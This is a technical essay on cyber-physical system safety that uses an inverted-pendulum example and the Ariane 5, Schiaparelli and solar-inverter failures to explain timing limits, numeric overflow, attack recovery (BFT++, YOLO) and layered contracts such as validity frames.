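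The effect of a missed deadline depends on what the motor and the operating system do next. The motor can hold its last command or drop to zero, and which is better depends on the system. The operating system can kill the late run, let it finish and skip the next one, or queue the next one behind it. Most methods for designing controllers assume the late run is killed, because this has the same effect on the physical system as a lost network packet, a problem control theorists had already studied. But common operating systems do not kill late runs unless an engineer adds that function. Seidel and colleagues point out that the usual program keeps running and checks the time only when it has finished. Many existing guarantees are therefore based on a model that does not match how computers usually handle late runs.

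Suppose the pendulum's program runs every 0.1 s (an illustrative figure), each run either takes effect at once or fails completely, and the motor holds its last command after a failure. A guarantee of one run in two allows gaps of 0.1 s and 0.2 s between successful runs, in any order. The quantity

V = 50θ² + 8θθ' + θ'²

falls over a gap of either length, so no order of gaps can make the loop unstable while the motor stays within its torque limit. A guarantee of one run in three also permits a steady gap of 0.3 s, which is above the 0.264 s limit. The rod then swings from side to side, and each swing is eventually 43% larger than the last.

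Larger values of k permit many more patterns. For example, there are 21,700 ways to meet at least 15 of 20 deadlines. *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) limits the number of misses in a row and uses the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth that any permitted sequence of matrices can produce. The loop is stable if this radius is below 1. *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) gives a simpler but stricter test. If a bound on the error is multiplied by ρ₀ in each normal run and by a larger factor ρ₁ in each skipped one, the loop is stable when ρ₀^m · ρ₁^(k−m) is below 1.

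Such tests typically start with a controller designed for perfect timing. Seidel and colleagues instead design the controller for the guarantee, and one version changes its gains according to which recent runs failed. They report that their controllers significantly outperformed traditional designs on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a rod hinged to the arm's end.

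A stable loop can still stray too far before it returns. In *A Formal Approach towards Safe and Stable Schedule Synthesis*, Banerjee, Duggirala and colleagues (2025) therefore also limit how far the system may deviate from the path it would follow if it missed no deadlines. They warn that some earlier methods, which controlled only this deviation, could produce schedules that make the system unstable. Their method finds, for each control task, a pattern of met and missed deadlines that satisfies both the stability requirement and the deviation limit. They tested it on 15 automotive benchmark systems.

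Both of these recent methods use linear models. The pendulum's motor has a torque limit, so a few misses in a row can carry the rod out of the recoverable set even if the linear loop is stable.

### Clocks on a network

When the sensor and the motor are attached to different computers, the delay of each message varies and the computers' clocks disagree. Ptides, Lee's second existence proof, is a way of programming such systems. It gives every sensor reading a time stamp and needs known bounds on the disagreement between clocks (e), the delay of a message (d) and the computing time.

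Suppose a computer has to combine its own reading, stamped t, with readings from elsewhere. It waits until its clock shows t + d + e, where d is the longest message delay and e is the largest clock error. By then, any message with an earlier stamp must have arrived. The computer then stamps its command with a later time, and the motor acts at that time. The order of events no longer depends on the network, and the varying delays become one constant delay. With illustrative figures of 50 ms for messages, 10 ms for clocks and 10 ms for computing, the pendulum's delay would be 70 ms, less than half its delay margin.

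The bounds must be known, but they don't have to be small. The protocol that sets most computers' clocks over the internet is accurate to tens of milliseconds, and a newer protocol for local networks is accurate to a few nanoseconds. Message delays on the open internet need a very pessimistic bound, which may exceed what a fast control loop can tolerate. If a message arrives with an earlier timestamp than one the computer has already processed, one of the bounds has failed, but the computer cannot determine which. A designer can choose tighter bounds to shorten the delay, but such faults will then occur more often.

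### Numbers that do not fit

Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits. A signed 16-bit integer, for example, can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. If the pendulum's program stored the tilt in such an integer, in units of 0.00001 rad (an illustrative choice), the largest tilt it could store would be 18.8°. If it then kept only the lowest 16 bits of a larger number, a tilt of 19° to the right would become about 18.5° to the left, and the motor would push the rod over. This number format would therefore rule out some states that the motor can handle, such as a rod at 19° that is already swinging back fast enough.

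Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so the steps between them widen as the numbers grow. A clock that counts seconds in 32-bit floating point moves in steps of 7.8 ms after a day, which is too coarse to measure a control period of 10 ms. Lee therefore advises against using floating-point numbers as the main representation of time. Rounding also changes a controller's commands slightly. *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) describes earlier work on keeping these changes within the robustness margin of the original design.

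### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to a number too large for the variable meant to hold it. The rocket had two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one in reserve, to measure its attitude and movement. Their software was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

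One part of this software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight, so that the launch crew could restart the countdown after a late hold without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. The Ariane programme had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

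The alignment program calculated a quantity related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer. The developers had analysed such conversions, found seven variables that might overflow, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because the computer was supposed to use at most 80% of its capacity, and because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those variables in range. The velocity variable did stay in range on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster.

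About 37 seconds after the ignition command, the number overflowed in the reserve unit, and a fraction of a second later in the active one. Both units shut down, as their specification required after any software exception. That rule was meant for random hardware faults, for which switching to an identical spare makes sense. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

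The hardware was working and the software followed its specification. But the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial units, so their tests did not cover it. Simulations of complete flights used a software substitute for the units, partly because the project regarded the real ones as already qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for the substitute, but saw a definite risk in relying on separate tests and previous use in Ariane 4. When investigators later ran the real software with the actual trajectory, the failure recurred. The Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits, which would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

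### What a proof about software covers

A formal proof can cover every case that a specification describes, which no series of tests can do. Mertoguno and colleagues recommend formal proofs, although these usually require engineers to redevelop the software from scratch, which is very expensive for existing systems. They describe formal methods as comparing a model of the implementation with a model of the specification. In the seL4 proof, the model of the implementation is the source code, so the physical chip is represented only by assumptions about how it behaves.

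Lee discusses a short C procedure that illustrates these assumptions. It replaces any number above 1000 with 1000. If the number is then positive, the procedure adds 1000 and raises an alarm if the sum is negative. The sum can never exceed 2000, far too small to overflow a 32-bit integer, so no correct execution raises the alarm. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that no other program overwrites the memory involved and that no stray particle flips a bit in the hardware.

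In *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Muzy (2026) makes the same criticism of formal verification in general. Engineers fix their assumptions about execution when they write the specification, and the methods do not include conditions for when the guarantees hold on physical hardware. Muzy proposes making these assumptions explicit and revising them after experiments on the real system.

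Proofs also depend on assumptions about inputs. To prove that Ariane's conversion could never overflow, the developers would have needed an upper bound on the velocity variable. A bound taken from Ariane 4's trajectory would have given a valid proof that did not apply to Ariane 5, but reviewers could have read the bound in the proof and compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory. In the actual project, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, the volume of documentation hid the assumption from outside reviewers.

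## How one layer pushes another out of its region, and why this is overlooked

Ariane 5 was flying normally when its horizontal velocity exceeded the range of a variable in its software. The physical layer was inside its own region of operation, but it pushed the software out of the region where the software worked. The reverse also happens, when a program that follows its specification drives a fault-free machine into an unrecoverable state.

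### Four combinations of physics and computing

Mertoguno and colleagues classify the possibilities by whether the physical system stays under control and whether the programs keep running as designed.

| | Computing stable | Computing unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Physics stable | Normal operation | Programs fail briefly, and inertia carries the machine through |
| Physics unstable | Programs work as designed, but the vehicle is lost | Both fail, as on Ariane 5 |

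Designers have traditionally focused on keeping the computing stable, and the physics is then generally stable too, as long as the system stays inside the designed region. Mertoguno and colleagues consider this approach prudent, but they stress the two mixed cases it does not cover, in which only the computing or only the physics is stable.

A vehicle can be lost even when its programs run correctly. If a gust leaves the pendulum's rod at rest at 15°, beyond the motor's limit of 11.7°, the rod falls although the program commands full torque on time and in the right direction. Someone who examined the computer afterwards would find no crash, no missed deadline and no wrong result. The Gripen's programs also ran as written while the aircraft went out of control.

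In the opposite case, the programs fail but the machine keeps working, because mechanical parts respond slowly compared with computers. Most take milliseconds or seconds, and a large tanker takes minutes to change direction. Mertoguno and colleagues put the control period at one or two orders of magnitude shorter than the machinery's response time, and the processor's clock period another five to seven orders of magnitude shorter. With the pendulum's motor off, the unstable part of the motion, z, takes 0.32 s to grow 2.7-fold. A control period of 10 ms is 32 times shorter, and a 1 GHz processor completes ten million clock cycles in it. If the control program skips one run, z grows by only 3%. Mertoguno and colleagues insist that the computing may be unstable only so briefly that the physical parts show no effect.

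### How long a machine can wait for its computer

BFT++ is a family of methods that use this waiting time to survive cyberattacks. The US Office of Naval Research developed the original concept. It builds on Byzantine fault tolerance, in which several copies of a controller process the same inputs so the system survives if one copy misbehaves. Identical copies are little help against an attack, because an input that takes over one takes over all of them. BFT++ therefore compiles the software differently for each copy, or runs the copies on different types of processor. A malicious input that takes over one copy will then almost certainly crash the others, which reveals the attack.

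Recovery requires a copy that the malicious input has not reached. One backup controller receives its inputs through a queue, so it runs a few control periods behind the rest. When another copy fails to deliver its output on time, the system empties the queue, including the malicious input, and restores the crashed copies. The method can work only if

T_crash ≤ D·T_sc ≤ T_d − T_r.

Here T_crash is the time between the attack and the crash, D is the number of slots in the queue, and T_sc is the control period, or scan cycle, so an input waits in the queue for D·T_sc. T_r is the recovery time, and T_d is the longest tolerable loss of control. The left-hand inequality ensures that the malicious input is still in the queue when the crash occurs. The right-hand inequality ensures that the worst-case time without correct control, which is the queue delay plus the recovery time, does not exceed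 T_d.

For the pendulum, T_d follows from the growth of z while the motor is off:

T_d = ln(0.204/|z|)/p, with p = 3.13 per second.

Suppose, for illustration, that the control period is 10 ms and recovery takes 300 ms. For a rod at rest, z equals the tilt.

| Tilt of the resting rod | T_d | Time left for the queue | Longest queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 rad (1.1°) | 0.74 s | 0.44 s | 44 slots |
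| 0.05 rad (2.9°) | 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 14 slots |
| 0.10 rad (5.7°) | 0.23 s | none | no length works |

If the rod starts at 0.10 rad, it is beyond recovery before the computers are running again. Even if every attack causes a crash within one control period, so that the queue needs only one slot, |z| must stay below 0.077 rad (4.4°). If the crash takes 50 ms, the queue needs five slots and the limit falls to 0.068 rad (3.9°). The region of operation of this computing design is therefore a set of tilts and speeds. An engineer who tests the recovery with no rod attached can measure the 300 ms exactly but can't tell from that test whether it is fast enough.

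The formula for T_d assumes that the motor is off during the interruption. If a hijacked controller instead pushes the rod outwards with full torque, the rod is lost after 0.22 s, less than the recovery time, even if it starts upright and motionless. The defence thus depends on a compromised program losing control of the motor quickly. Mertoguno and colleagues therefore recommend "software brittleness", which means building programs that crash promptly when an attack succeeds.

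The inequality does not account for the delay that a long queue adds to the backup's readings. With 14 slots, the readings are 140 ms old, and the pendulum's delay margin is 157 ms, so a backup that controlled the motor from them would be close to instability. With 44 slots, the delay would far exceed the margin. Repeated attacks are also a problem, because each 300 ms recovery multiplies z by 2.6. Two recoveries in immediate succession would take z from 0.05 to 0.33 rad, and the rod would fall even though no attacker had controlled the motor. Mertoguno and colleagues counter this with filters, which they call shims, that block any input that has already caused a crash.

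A cheaper method from Columbia University, YOLO ("You Only Live Once"), needs only one controller. It restarts the controller at regular intervals from a read-only copy of the software, so an attacker keeps control for at most one interval. Its developers have demonstrated it on an engine controller, a drone and a missile launcher. Restarting and working out the machine's state again must also fit within T_d. A later framework that covers both methods divides a drone's states into a desired zone, a zone of tolerance and a danger zone. The drone can safely enter the danger zone only while its computers are working normally, much as the pendulum can safely exceed 4.4° only while no recovery is needed.

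### A saturated sensor above Mars

Inertia can carry a machine through a gap in its computer's commands, but it cannot correct a wrong number that stays in memory. On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli opened its parachute above Mars at about twice the speed of sound. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the official inquiry's report, traces the lander's crash to the few seconds after the parachute opened.

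The opening parachute set the capsule swinging about 2.5 times a second. The capsule briefly turned faster than its inertial measurement unit could measure, so the unit set a saturation flag. While the flag was set, the navigation software treated the capsule as turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The software added up this assumed rotation and calculated an orientation that was wrong by about 165°, as if the capsule were almost upside down.

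The swinging soon died away and the capsule descended normally, but the error remained. When the radar came on, it measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software calculated the altitude by multiplying this distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt. Because the estimated tilt exceeded 90°, the cosine was negative and the calculated altitude was below ground. A check comparing the radar with the navigation data failed for more than 5 seconds. The designers had considered only a faulty radar as a cause of such a mismatch. Because landing without radar was impossible, they had programmed the software to use the radar readings anyway after a time limit.

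The software then released the parachute and fired the thrusters, as it would for a lander close to the ground. One rule switched the thrusters off when the lander's combined potential and kinetic energy fell below a limit, and the large negative altitude put the energy below that limit at once. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. Schiaparelli fell from 3.7 km and hit the surface at about 150 m/s.

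The inquiry found no sign of a broken component and concluded that the software had performed as expected. The project's main error was to believe that the saturation flag would stay set for 15 ms. Nobody recorded its real duration when the unit was delivered or tested saturation afterwards. At 150° per second, a rate that was exceeded in simulations before the flight, 15 ms adds about 2° of error, whereas an error of 165° takes about a second to build up. Tolker-Nielsen judges that if the flag had lasted 15 ms, the landing would probably have succeeded and the project's other weaknesses would probably never have been discovered.

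One of those weaknesses was the parachute model, which omitted the rapid changes in the canopy's area that occur at supersonic speeds. Those changes alone were enough to explain the fast rotation. The team had run many simulations with randomly varied conditions, but varying the conditions cannot reveal an effect that the model leaves out. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran a more detailed model and found many cases in which the sensor saturated.

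A simple test could have caught the error later in the descent, because a lander cannot be below ground while it is still falling, or drop from 3.7 km to below ground in one second. The radar's echo also contradicted the estimated orientation, since an upside-down lander would have pointed its radar at the sky. The inquiry recommended checks of this kind, along with fallback modes, because a check is useful only if the software can respond sensibly when the check fails.

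### Solar inverters that misread the grid

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Its program also measures the grid's voltage and frequency, and disconnects the inverter when either leaves set limits. On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused 15 short circuits on high-voltage lines. Protection equipment cleared all of them normally. The most serious was cleared in about 40 ms and did not cut off any of the solar plants, but it still led to the loss of 1,178 MW of solar power, according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) by NERC, which sets North American reliability standards.

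About 700 MW of the loss came from a measurement error. The short circuit distorted the voltage wave, so the inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz, at which they were set to disconnect within 10 ms. The grid's real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. The inverters disconnected in less than one cycle, which lasts 16.7 ms at 60 Hz. A frequency estimate over such a short time may be accurate for a regular wave, but it can be badly wrong for a distorted one. Roughly another 450 MW came from inverters that stayed connected but stopped feeding current because the voltage was low. Their output took about two minutes to return to its earlier level.

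Losing generation lowers the grid's actual frequency, so a false low-frequency reading can contribute to a real drop. NERC traced the 10 ms setting partly to its own standard, which included a table listing an instantaneous trip at 57 Hz or below. Many manufacturers read this as a requirement. NERC recommended clarifying that inverters may trip in that range if their equipment needs protection, but do not have to. Once the grid operators knew what to look for, they found eleven such losses of generation in less than nine months, four of them on the day of the fire.

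The affected manufacturers recommended a longer delay before tripping, which deals with that measurement error, but others remained. According to ERCOT (2022), the Texas grid operator, a disturbance near Odessa in 2022 reduced solar generation by 1,709 MW, and 9 of the 14 plants involved had also lost output in a similar event in May 2021. One cause was a protection that disconnects an inverter when the voltage wave suddenly shifts in time. It is mainly used on local distribution lines, where it protects repair crews. It is not required on the high-voltage grid, according to a later update by ERCOT (2022), but inverters need it for a common product certification. The manufacturer advised plant owners to raise the threshold from 15° to 35° or switch the protection off.

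Planners could not foresee such losses because their grid models misrepresented the inverters. TRC's *Insights from the Odessa II Power System Disturbance*, a consultancy's summary of the official findings, lists wrong parameters, missing protections, and standard library models that did not match the real controls. In such a model, an inverter stays connected during a fault that would disconnect the real one.

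The problem has continued despite several warnings. Nine Utah plants lost 921 MW after a normally cleared fault, and NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* notes that owners often fail to address known performance issues. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more events in 2024, with losses of up to 1,046 MW.

### Tracing drone crashes from the motion to the code

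Investigators of a drone crash usually have a flight log of positions, speeds and commands, but no record of what the control program was doing. *From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents MAYDAY, a tool that connects the flight log to the program's execution. It targets bugs in which the program implements a sound control law incorrectly, for example by accepting a setting that makes the control loop unstable.

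MAYDAY starts from a graph of how the variables in a drone's control laws depend on each other. A position controller sets the target for a velocity controller, which sets the target for an acceleration controller, and so on for each direction and rotation. Before the flight, the tool uses this graph to select the parts of the program that handle those variables and adds code to log their execution. After a crash, it searches the flight log for the controller that went wrong first and identifies the variable that caused the error. Then it traces that variable back through the program's log to a small piece of code.

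Kim and colleagues tested MAYDAY on ten accidents caused by real bugs in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source flight program. For safety, they ran the program with a simulated drone. In one accident, the drone picks up a package and the operator raises a control gain to maintain speed with the heavier load. Because of a bug, ArduPilot doesn't check whether the new gain is too large. The drone flies straight without trouble, but soon after a right-angle turn it becomes unstable and crashes. The gain multiplies the difference between desired and actual velocity, which is almost zero in steady flight, so the excessive value has no effect until the turn. The control loop runs more than 9,000 times between the operator's command and the first visible deviation.

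In all ten cases, the code that MAYDAY selected contained the bug. The selections ranged from 22 to 137 lines, or 7 to 50 basic blocks, which are stretches of code without branches. A comparison method that used only the source code and the ordinary flight log left more than 4,000 blocks to inspect in every case. Two general bug-finding tools, Cppcheck and Coverity, found none of the bugs. They have no information about the control law, so they cannot distinguish an unstable gain from a stable one. RVFuzzer, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers, tries many settings in simulated flight. It triggered eight of the bugs but did not locate them in the code.

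On a real quadcopter, the logging took 7.6% of each control period and produced up to 1.3 GB in half an hour. Kim and colleagues attribute this modest overhead to the control loop's low frequency compared with the processor's, a difference that BFT++ also uses.

The study shows how one layer's limits can leave another unprotected. Four of the bugs were only partly repaired, because the added checks run before take-off but do not cover changes during flight. The developers replied that checking every parameter might make the program too large for the memory of some small flight computers. The study cannot show how common such accidents are, because Kim and colleagues chose the ten cases for variety and excluded broken hardware, attacks on sensors and ordinary software faults.

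Safety checks can also describe the physical world incorrectly. In *Cyber-Physical Inconsistency Vulnerability Identification for Safety Checks*, Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) looked for such checks and found ten exploitable flaws in four control programs. In 2026, Georgia Tech researchers announced FIRA, a tool that examines crashes of machine-learning drones for signs of a tampered model.

### Why engineers overlook the interactions

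The layers belong to different disciplines. *Cyber-Physical Analysis and Hardening of Robotic Aerial Vehicle Controllers*, a dissertation from the MAYDAY project, observes that earlier security work focused on either software or control and could miss threats that arise between them. Mertoguno and colleagues similarly complain that defences against cyberattacks focus on networks and operators' screens because these resemble the office computers that security specialists already know.

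The layers also come from different companies. For *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) interviewed five people who work with AI in medical devices and cars. A project manager at a device company described putting together parts "that have been developed almost entirely separately" and only then having to understand how they act together. A security expert recalled a car braking system with about twenty sensors, all using machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign off the system told him there was no machine learning on the vehicle. The braking example is one person's recollection in a very small study, but it resembles the Schiaparelli case, where the main contractor wrote the mathematical model of the sensor and the supplier never formally validated it.

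Testing usually follows the same divisions. Schiaparelli's test bench included the real inertial unit, but only to check its wiring and the signs of its signals. The bench could not simulate motion for the unit, so no test covered the full sequence from a saturated sensor to a landing decision. Full-system tests might not have been enough either. Tolker-Nielsen notes that a cancelled high-altitude parachute drop would have missed the problem because it would have been subsonic.

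Engineers often treat a fast layer as instantaneous, assuming that it finishes before a slower one begins to change. This is reasonable for the pendulum's 10 ms control period but not for its 300 ms recovery, which is about as long as the rod takes to fall significantly. On Schiaparelli, a 15 ms flag would have covered 4% of one swing, but the real flag apparently lasted for two or more swings. The inverters had the opposite problem, because they reacted too fast for the quantity they were measuring.

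Engineers also lack a common language for describing what passes between layers. Damodaran and Rowe, in *Limitations on Observability of Effects in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write that the behaviour of such systems is hard to model partly because control, physical, software and hardware models must be reconciled, and that some components have no documented specification. They also show that a controller's picture of the process can be wrong even if its model is complete and correct, for instance when a false signal reports a change that is possible but did not happen. The receiving program cannot recognise such a signal if the interface specifies only the format of a number. Schiaparelli's sensor specification omitted the duration of the flag, and NERC's table did not make clear whether "trip" was a permission or a requirement. Assume-guarantee contracts, which state the conditions a component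 relies on and what it delivers, are meant to provide a common language.

These cases give some support to Mertoguno and colleagues' claim that practitioners often ignore the limits of their models. Accident investigations cannot show how often this happens, since they leave out the projects in which the layers worked together. The inverter record is stronger evidence because the same kind of failure recurred at the same plants after official warnings, so ignorance alone cannot explain it. Money and deadlines also matter. Schiaparelli's project was constantly short of funds and gave up its redundant electronics. It also had to meet a launch window that opens only every 26 months, and the inquiry concluded that this pressure encouraged shortcuts in how failures were handled.

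### When separate layers are a sound design

Engineers have good reason to keep layers separate, because it reduces testing and repeated analysis. If a system has five layers, each with 100 conditions worth testing, testing each layer separately takes 500 tests, while testing every combination takes ten billion. Without separation, engineers who changed the radio would also have to repeat the analysis of the airframe. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, defend layers as a way to divide responsibility and to provide defined points at which to trace a fault. They also write that failures "rarely remain confined to their layer of origin", and consider analysis of single components insufficient. "Rarely" is a judgement from the literature, not a measured rate. The claim is compatible with their defence of layers,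 because a fault is easier to trace across a defined boundary.

Designing layers separately is sound as long as each layer keeps its outputs within limits that the next layer's designer knows, including limits on time, and signals when it leaves its region. Schiaparelli's sensor raised its flag when it saturated, but the navigation software treated the saturated value as a measurement.

The programmer who writes the pendulum's recovery software does not need the equation of the rod, only the limit of 0.31 s on queue and recovery time combined. The control engineer does not need to know how the copies of the program differ. But this limit is correct only while |z| is below 0.077 rad, so the control layer has to keep the rod in that range, even though the motor alone could recover it from 0.204 rad. The design gives up more than half of the tilts from which the rod could be saved so that the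 two engineers can work separately.

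## Writing down each layer's limits so that they can be checked together

The pendulum's limit of 0.31 s is correct only together with the limit of 0.077 rad on |z|. If each engineer writes down only one of these numbers, someone can later reuse it without noticing that it depends on the other, much as Ariane's developers reused the inertial software. Engineers record such conditions mainly as validity frames, which state where a single model holds, and assume-guarantee contracts, which connect components.

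### Validity frames

Bernard Zeigler, a founder of simulation theory, introduced the experimental frame, a description of the conditions under which someone experiments on a system or its model. In 2021 Bert Van Acker and colleagues extended this idea into a formal record of a model's limits. Biglari and Denil (2023), in *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames*, list its eight entries. Four of them define the limits:

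- the modelled properties, which are the quantities the model is meant to predict
- the influencing factors, which are conditions outside the model that affect its accuracy
- the validity range
- the validation activities, which are the experiments and tests that establish the range

The other four describe the model's structure, connect the properties and factors to it, and specify the platform that runs it.

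*Exploring Validity Frames in Practice*, by Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues, builds a validity frame for Ohm's law as a model of a resistor. The property is the relation between voltage and current, and the influencing factor is the surrounding temperature. Their experiment raises the voltage at 50 °C and compares the measured current with the model's prediction. With a tolerance of 0.001 A, the model is valid up to 48.1 V. At higher voltages, effects that the model omits, such as the resistor heating itself, make the error too large. The limit changes with the surrounding temperature, so the frame has to store a curve of voltage limits against temperature. It can also store how fast the error grows beyond the limit, so a user can judge how much harm a small excursion does. *Validity frame-enabled model-based engineering processes* points out that engineers can reason about validity later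 only if someone recorded it at design time.

### A prediction model that depends on an indicator light

Biglari and Denil applied validity frames to a simulated car on a motorway. The car is catching up with a slower car, which is catching up with a third. To decide whether to change lanes, the control program predicts where the other cars will be. One model calculates position from speed and acceleration, and another leaves out acceleration and needs less computation. Both assume that the other cars stay in their lanes.

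When the middle car's indicator is off, the simulated car changes lanes. When the indicator is blinking, neither model is valid, because the middle car is about to move over. The program then needs a model that simulates every car's lane changes, which takes much more computation, and with this model the simulated car stays in its lane. The indicator is an influencing factor because it determines which models are valid, but no model controls it. Biglari and Denil converted their frames by hand into a decision tree before the run, so that the program can find a suitable model quickly on the road.

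Where both simple models are valid, the program uses the one that needs less computation if it leads to the same decision. The tolerance therefore depends on the decision rather than on a distance in metres, so a large error in position is harmless if the car would do the same anyway. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) also uses the decision-maker's context to find where a model is valid.

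The study assumes that its models are already validated and that suitable frames exist, so it doesn't test the hardest part of the method. Biglari and Denil say they could have added traffic, road and weather conditions as factors. Without these factors, the decision tree selects the same model on ice as on a dry road.

### Contracts between components

Contracts come from software engineering. A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever its inputs meet A. If the inputs violate A, G may not hold.

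In *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024) write the validity range of a simulation model as a contract. Its assumption states the operating conditions, and its guarantee limits the model's error. They want a computer to select suitable models for each test of an automated car, which requires three operations.

Refinement determines whether one component can replace another. A contract (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁) if its assumptions are no stricter and its guarantees are at least as strong, which means that A₂ contains A₁ and G₂ lies within G₁. Ariane 4's inertial unit fails this test for Ariane 5 because it assumed a smaller range of velocities than Ariane 5 reached.

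Composition combines two contracts into one that guarantees both G₁ and G₂ and requires the surroundings to meet only the assumptions that the components do not already meet for each other. The quotient derives what a missing part must do from the contract for the whole system and the contracts of its existing parts. An engineer can send the result to a supplier as a requirement.

Writing a contract for the pendulum's two layers can reveal a missing guarantee. Suppose the control layer guarantees that |z| is at most 0.05 rad at the start of every interruption, and the software layer guarantees that no interruption lasts longer than 0.31 s. An interruption can then raise z to 0.132 rad, which the motor can still handle, but the controller needs almost 0.3 s to bring z back to 0.05 rad. If a new interruption begins sooner, the control layer's guarantee fails. The software layer therefore also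 has to guarantee at least 0.3 s of normal control between interruptions.

Each layer now relies on the other, but the argument is not circular, because the state at the start of each interruption depends only on what happened before it. If the guarantees hold for the first interruption, they hold for the second, and so on.

### Contracts between levels

Components at the same level usually exchange signals of the same kind, but different levels use different models and timing. A planner may decide twice a second using a model with two variables, while the controller below it acts continuously on a machine with five variables. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) develops a contract for levels that differ in this way.

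The planner runs once every T_s seconds and sends the lower layer a target, which stays constant until the next run. The lower layer steers the machine towards that target. The planner's model treats this tracking as perfect, so any tracking error or disturbance becomes an error in the model's predictions.

| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Each one-step prediction error is at most ε_E | The target changes by at most r̄ per step, and the system approaches its goal to within a distance that depends on ε_E |
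| Lower layer | Disturbances stay within a known bound, and the target changes by at most r̄ per step | The machine always stays in its safe set, and at the end of each step it is within ε_L of the target |

An engineer can then check the two layers against each other in three steps.

1. Going down, the planner's targets must lie within what the lower layer assumes. Here this means that the planner never changes the target by more than r̄.
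2. Going up, the lower layer's tracking error must lie within what the planner assumes. A tracking error of ε_L must therefore cause a prediction error of no more than ε_E.
3. The planner's period T_s must be at least as long as the lower layer's settling time, so that the planner measures the machine only after it has settled.

If these checks succeed, each layer satisfies its own contract, and the planner can always find a plan, then the whole system stays safe and ends up near its goal. The remaining distance depends on ε_E, and the designer has to confirm that it is small enough. The proof proceeds one planning period at a time, like the argument about the pendulum's interruptions.

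A reference governor in the lower layer keeps the machine safe regardless of what the planner does. This program moves the target gradually and stops moving it when the tracking error comes too close to a safety threshold. If the planner fails to find a plan and repeats its last target, the machine stays safe but may make no progress. Takayama and colleagues applied this protection to the target rather than the motor command because filtering the command would change the tracking behaviour that the planner's model relies on.

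### A battery and a supercapacitor

Takayama and colleagues tested the contract in a simulation of a battery and a supercapacitor that supply the same 400-volt line. The supercapacitor absorbs fast disturbances, and the battery slowly charges to a target. The voltage must stay between 380 and 420 V, and the supercapacitor's current must not exceed 12 A in either direction.

The planner runs every 0.5 s and looks 10 s ahead. The lower layer's certified settling time is 0.43 s, so the timing condition holds with a 13% margin. To achieve this, Takayama and colleagues made the lower loop four times faster, which also required a supercapacitor whose current can change more quickly. The guaranteed voltage error after settling is 0.013 V. In the simulation, the voltage stayed between 400.0 and 400.3 V despite a changing load, and the battery reached its target after about 3.8 s.

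The lower layer settled in about 0.23 s, roughly half the certified time. Takayama and colleagues acknowledge that their timing condition is conservative when the controller cancels a known load in advance, as it did here. A planner using the measured time could have run about twice as often.

The certificate is too optimistic in another respect. It uses an overshoot factor, which is a bound on how far an error can grow before it decays. Takayama and colleagues fitted this factor to a simulated run after the fact and got 29.2, but the equations of the loop give about 70 in the worst case. With that value, their formula gives a settling time of 0.48 s and the margin shrinks to 5%. The evidence that the voltage error is within 0.013 V by that time comes from simulation, and the formula guarantees only a much looser bound.

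The contract also did not guarantee that the supercapacitor's charge would stay within its limits. The planner's one-step prediction error was about 0.06 ampere-seconds for the battery's charge but 1.75 for the supercapacitor's. Over 20 steps, the supercapacitor errors add up to more than any useful margin, so the planner treats these limits as soft constraints, which it may violate.

### How often the pendulum's target may change

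Suppose a supervisor tells the pendulum to hold a small tilt r instead of standing upright. The controller becomes u = −25.81 θ − 8 θ' + 16 r, which keeps both poles at −4. After a change of target, the fraction of the change that remains after t seconds is

(1 + 4t)·e^(−4t).

The remaining error falls to 2% of the change in target after about 1.5 s. A supervisor whose model assumes the rod is on target to within 2% should therefore wait at least that long between changes. If it changes the target every half second, 41% of each change still remains when the next one arrives. The loop stays stable as long as the motor does not saturate, but the supervisor's predictions are wrong. A supervisor that can tolerate an error of 9% may change the target every second.

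The motor also limits how much the targets can change. If targets stay within 0.05 rad of upright and change by at most 0.08 rad, the torque never exceeds about 1.8 N·m. These figures are illustrative. The two limits on the targets, together with the 1.5 s, form the assumption in the lower layer's contract.

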